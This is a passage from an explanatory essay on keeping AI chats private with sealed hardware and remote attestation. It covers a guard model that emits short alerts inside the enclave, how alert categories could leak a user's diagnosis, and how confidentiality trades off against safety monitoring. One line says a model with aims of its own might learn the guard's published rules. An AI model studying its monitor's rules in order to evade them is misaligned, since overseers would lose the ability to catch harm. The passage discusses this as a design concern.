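Sealed hardware offers a way around this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and encrypt its memory, so that even the computer's operators can't read it. Before the nurse sends anything, her phone checks which program the processor is running, a step called *remote attestation*. The processor sends back a hash of the program, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the hash matches that of a version outside experts have inspected, her phone encrypts the message so that only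 the protected area can decrypt it. The model generates its reply there, and the program encrypts the reply for her phone and then erases the conversation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, works in a broadly similar way.

The nurse still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of mistakes. A flaw in the hardware could also expose the text.

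If the protected program contains only the model, the provider can't monitor conversations. It would then know roughly as much about steering as the developer of an open-weight model does, although it could still correct the model for everyone at once. To keep some monitoring, the provider can put a guard model inside the protected program and let out only a short alert. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that such technology can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

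OpenAI's Private Safety Processing attempts a similar compromise. But a system has to remember something between conversations to find patterns over weeks, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out. Gogia adds that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer.

Even a short alert can reveal a secret, depending on who defines the categories. Suppose an alert contains one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, so only 32 alerts are possible. "Medical advice, level 3" reveals little about the nurse. But if the provider could quietly redefine a category as "the user has epilepsy", the same system would reveal her diagnosis. Users would therefore need a way to check the guard's rules as well as its code. Publishing the rules would help people who want to evade them, and a model with an aim of its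 own might learn them too.

The provider also can't tell from an alert what went wrong. If it learned that its model had given level 3 medical advice 400 times this week, it would have good reason to investigate, but it couldn't read the replies, rerun the conversations or see whether they all concerned epilepsy. It could ask the affected users to share their chats, or let a second model inside the protected area write a general description of the fault. That description would help engineers but reveal a little more about the users.

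The guard could also send its full alert to the user. This would be a poor way to stop misuse, because it would tell an attacker what triggered the alert. For the nurse it is close to ideal, since she is the person in danger and already knows everything in the chat. Monitoring for steering may therefore be easier to reconcile with confidentiality than monitoring for misuse, at least when the user is willing to heed the alert. Someone as convinced as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly was might dismiss it, and a provider that couldn't read the chats would have no way to send help.

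A provider that can open a conversation in an emergency can also open it under a court order, but a provider without that access has to leave some people in danger. No design avoids this choice completely, and at present it is mostly businesses that get to make it. OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so a bank can keep its spreadsheets from OpenAI's reviewers, but a nurse who asks ChatGPT about her seizures at home can't keep that conversation from them.
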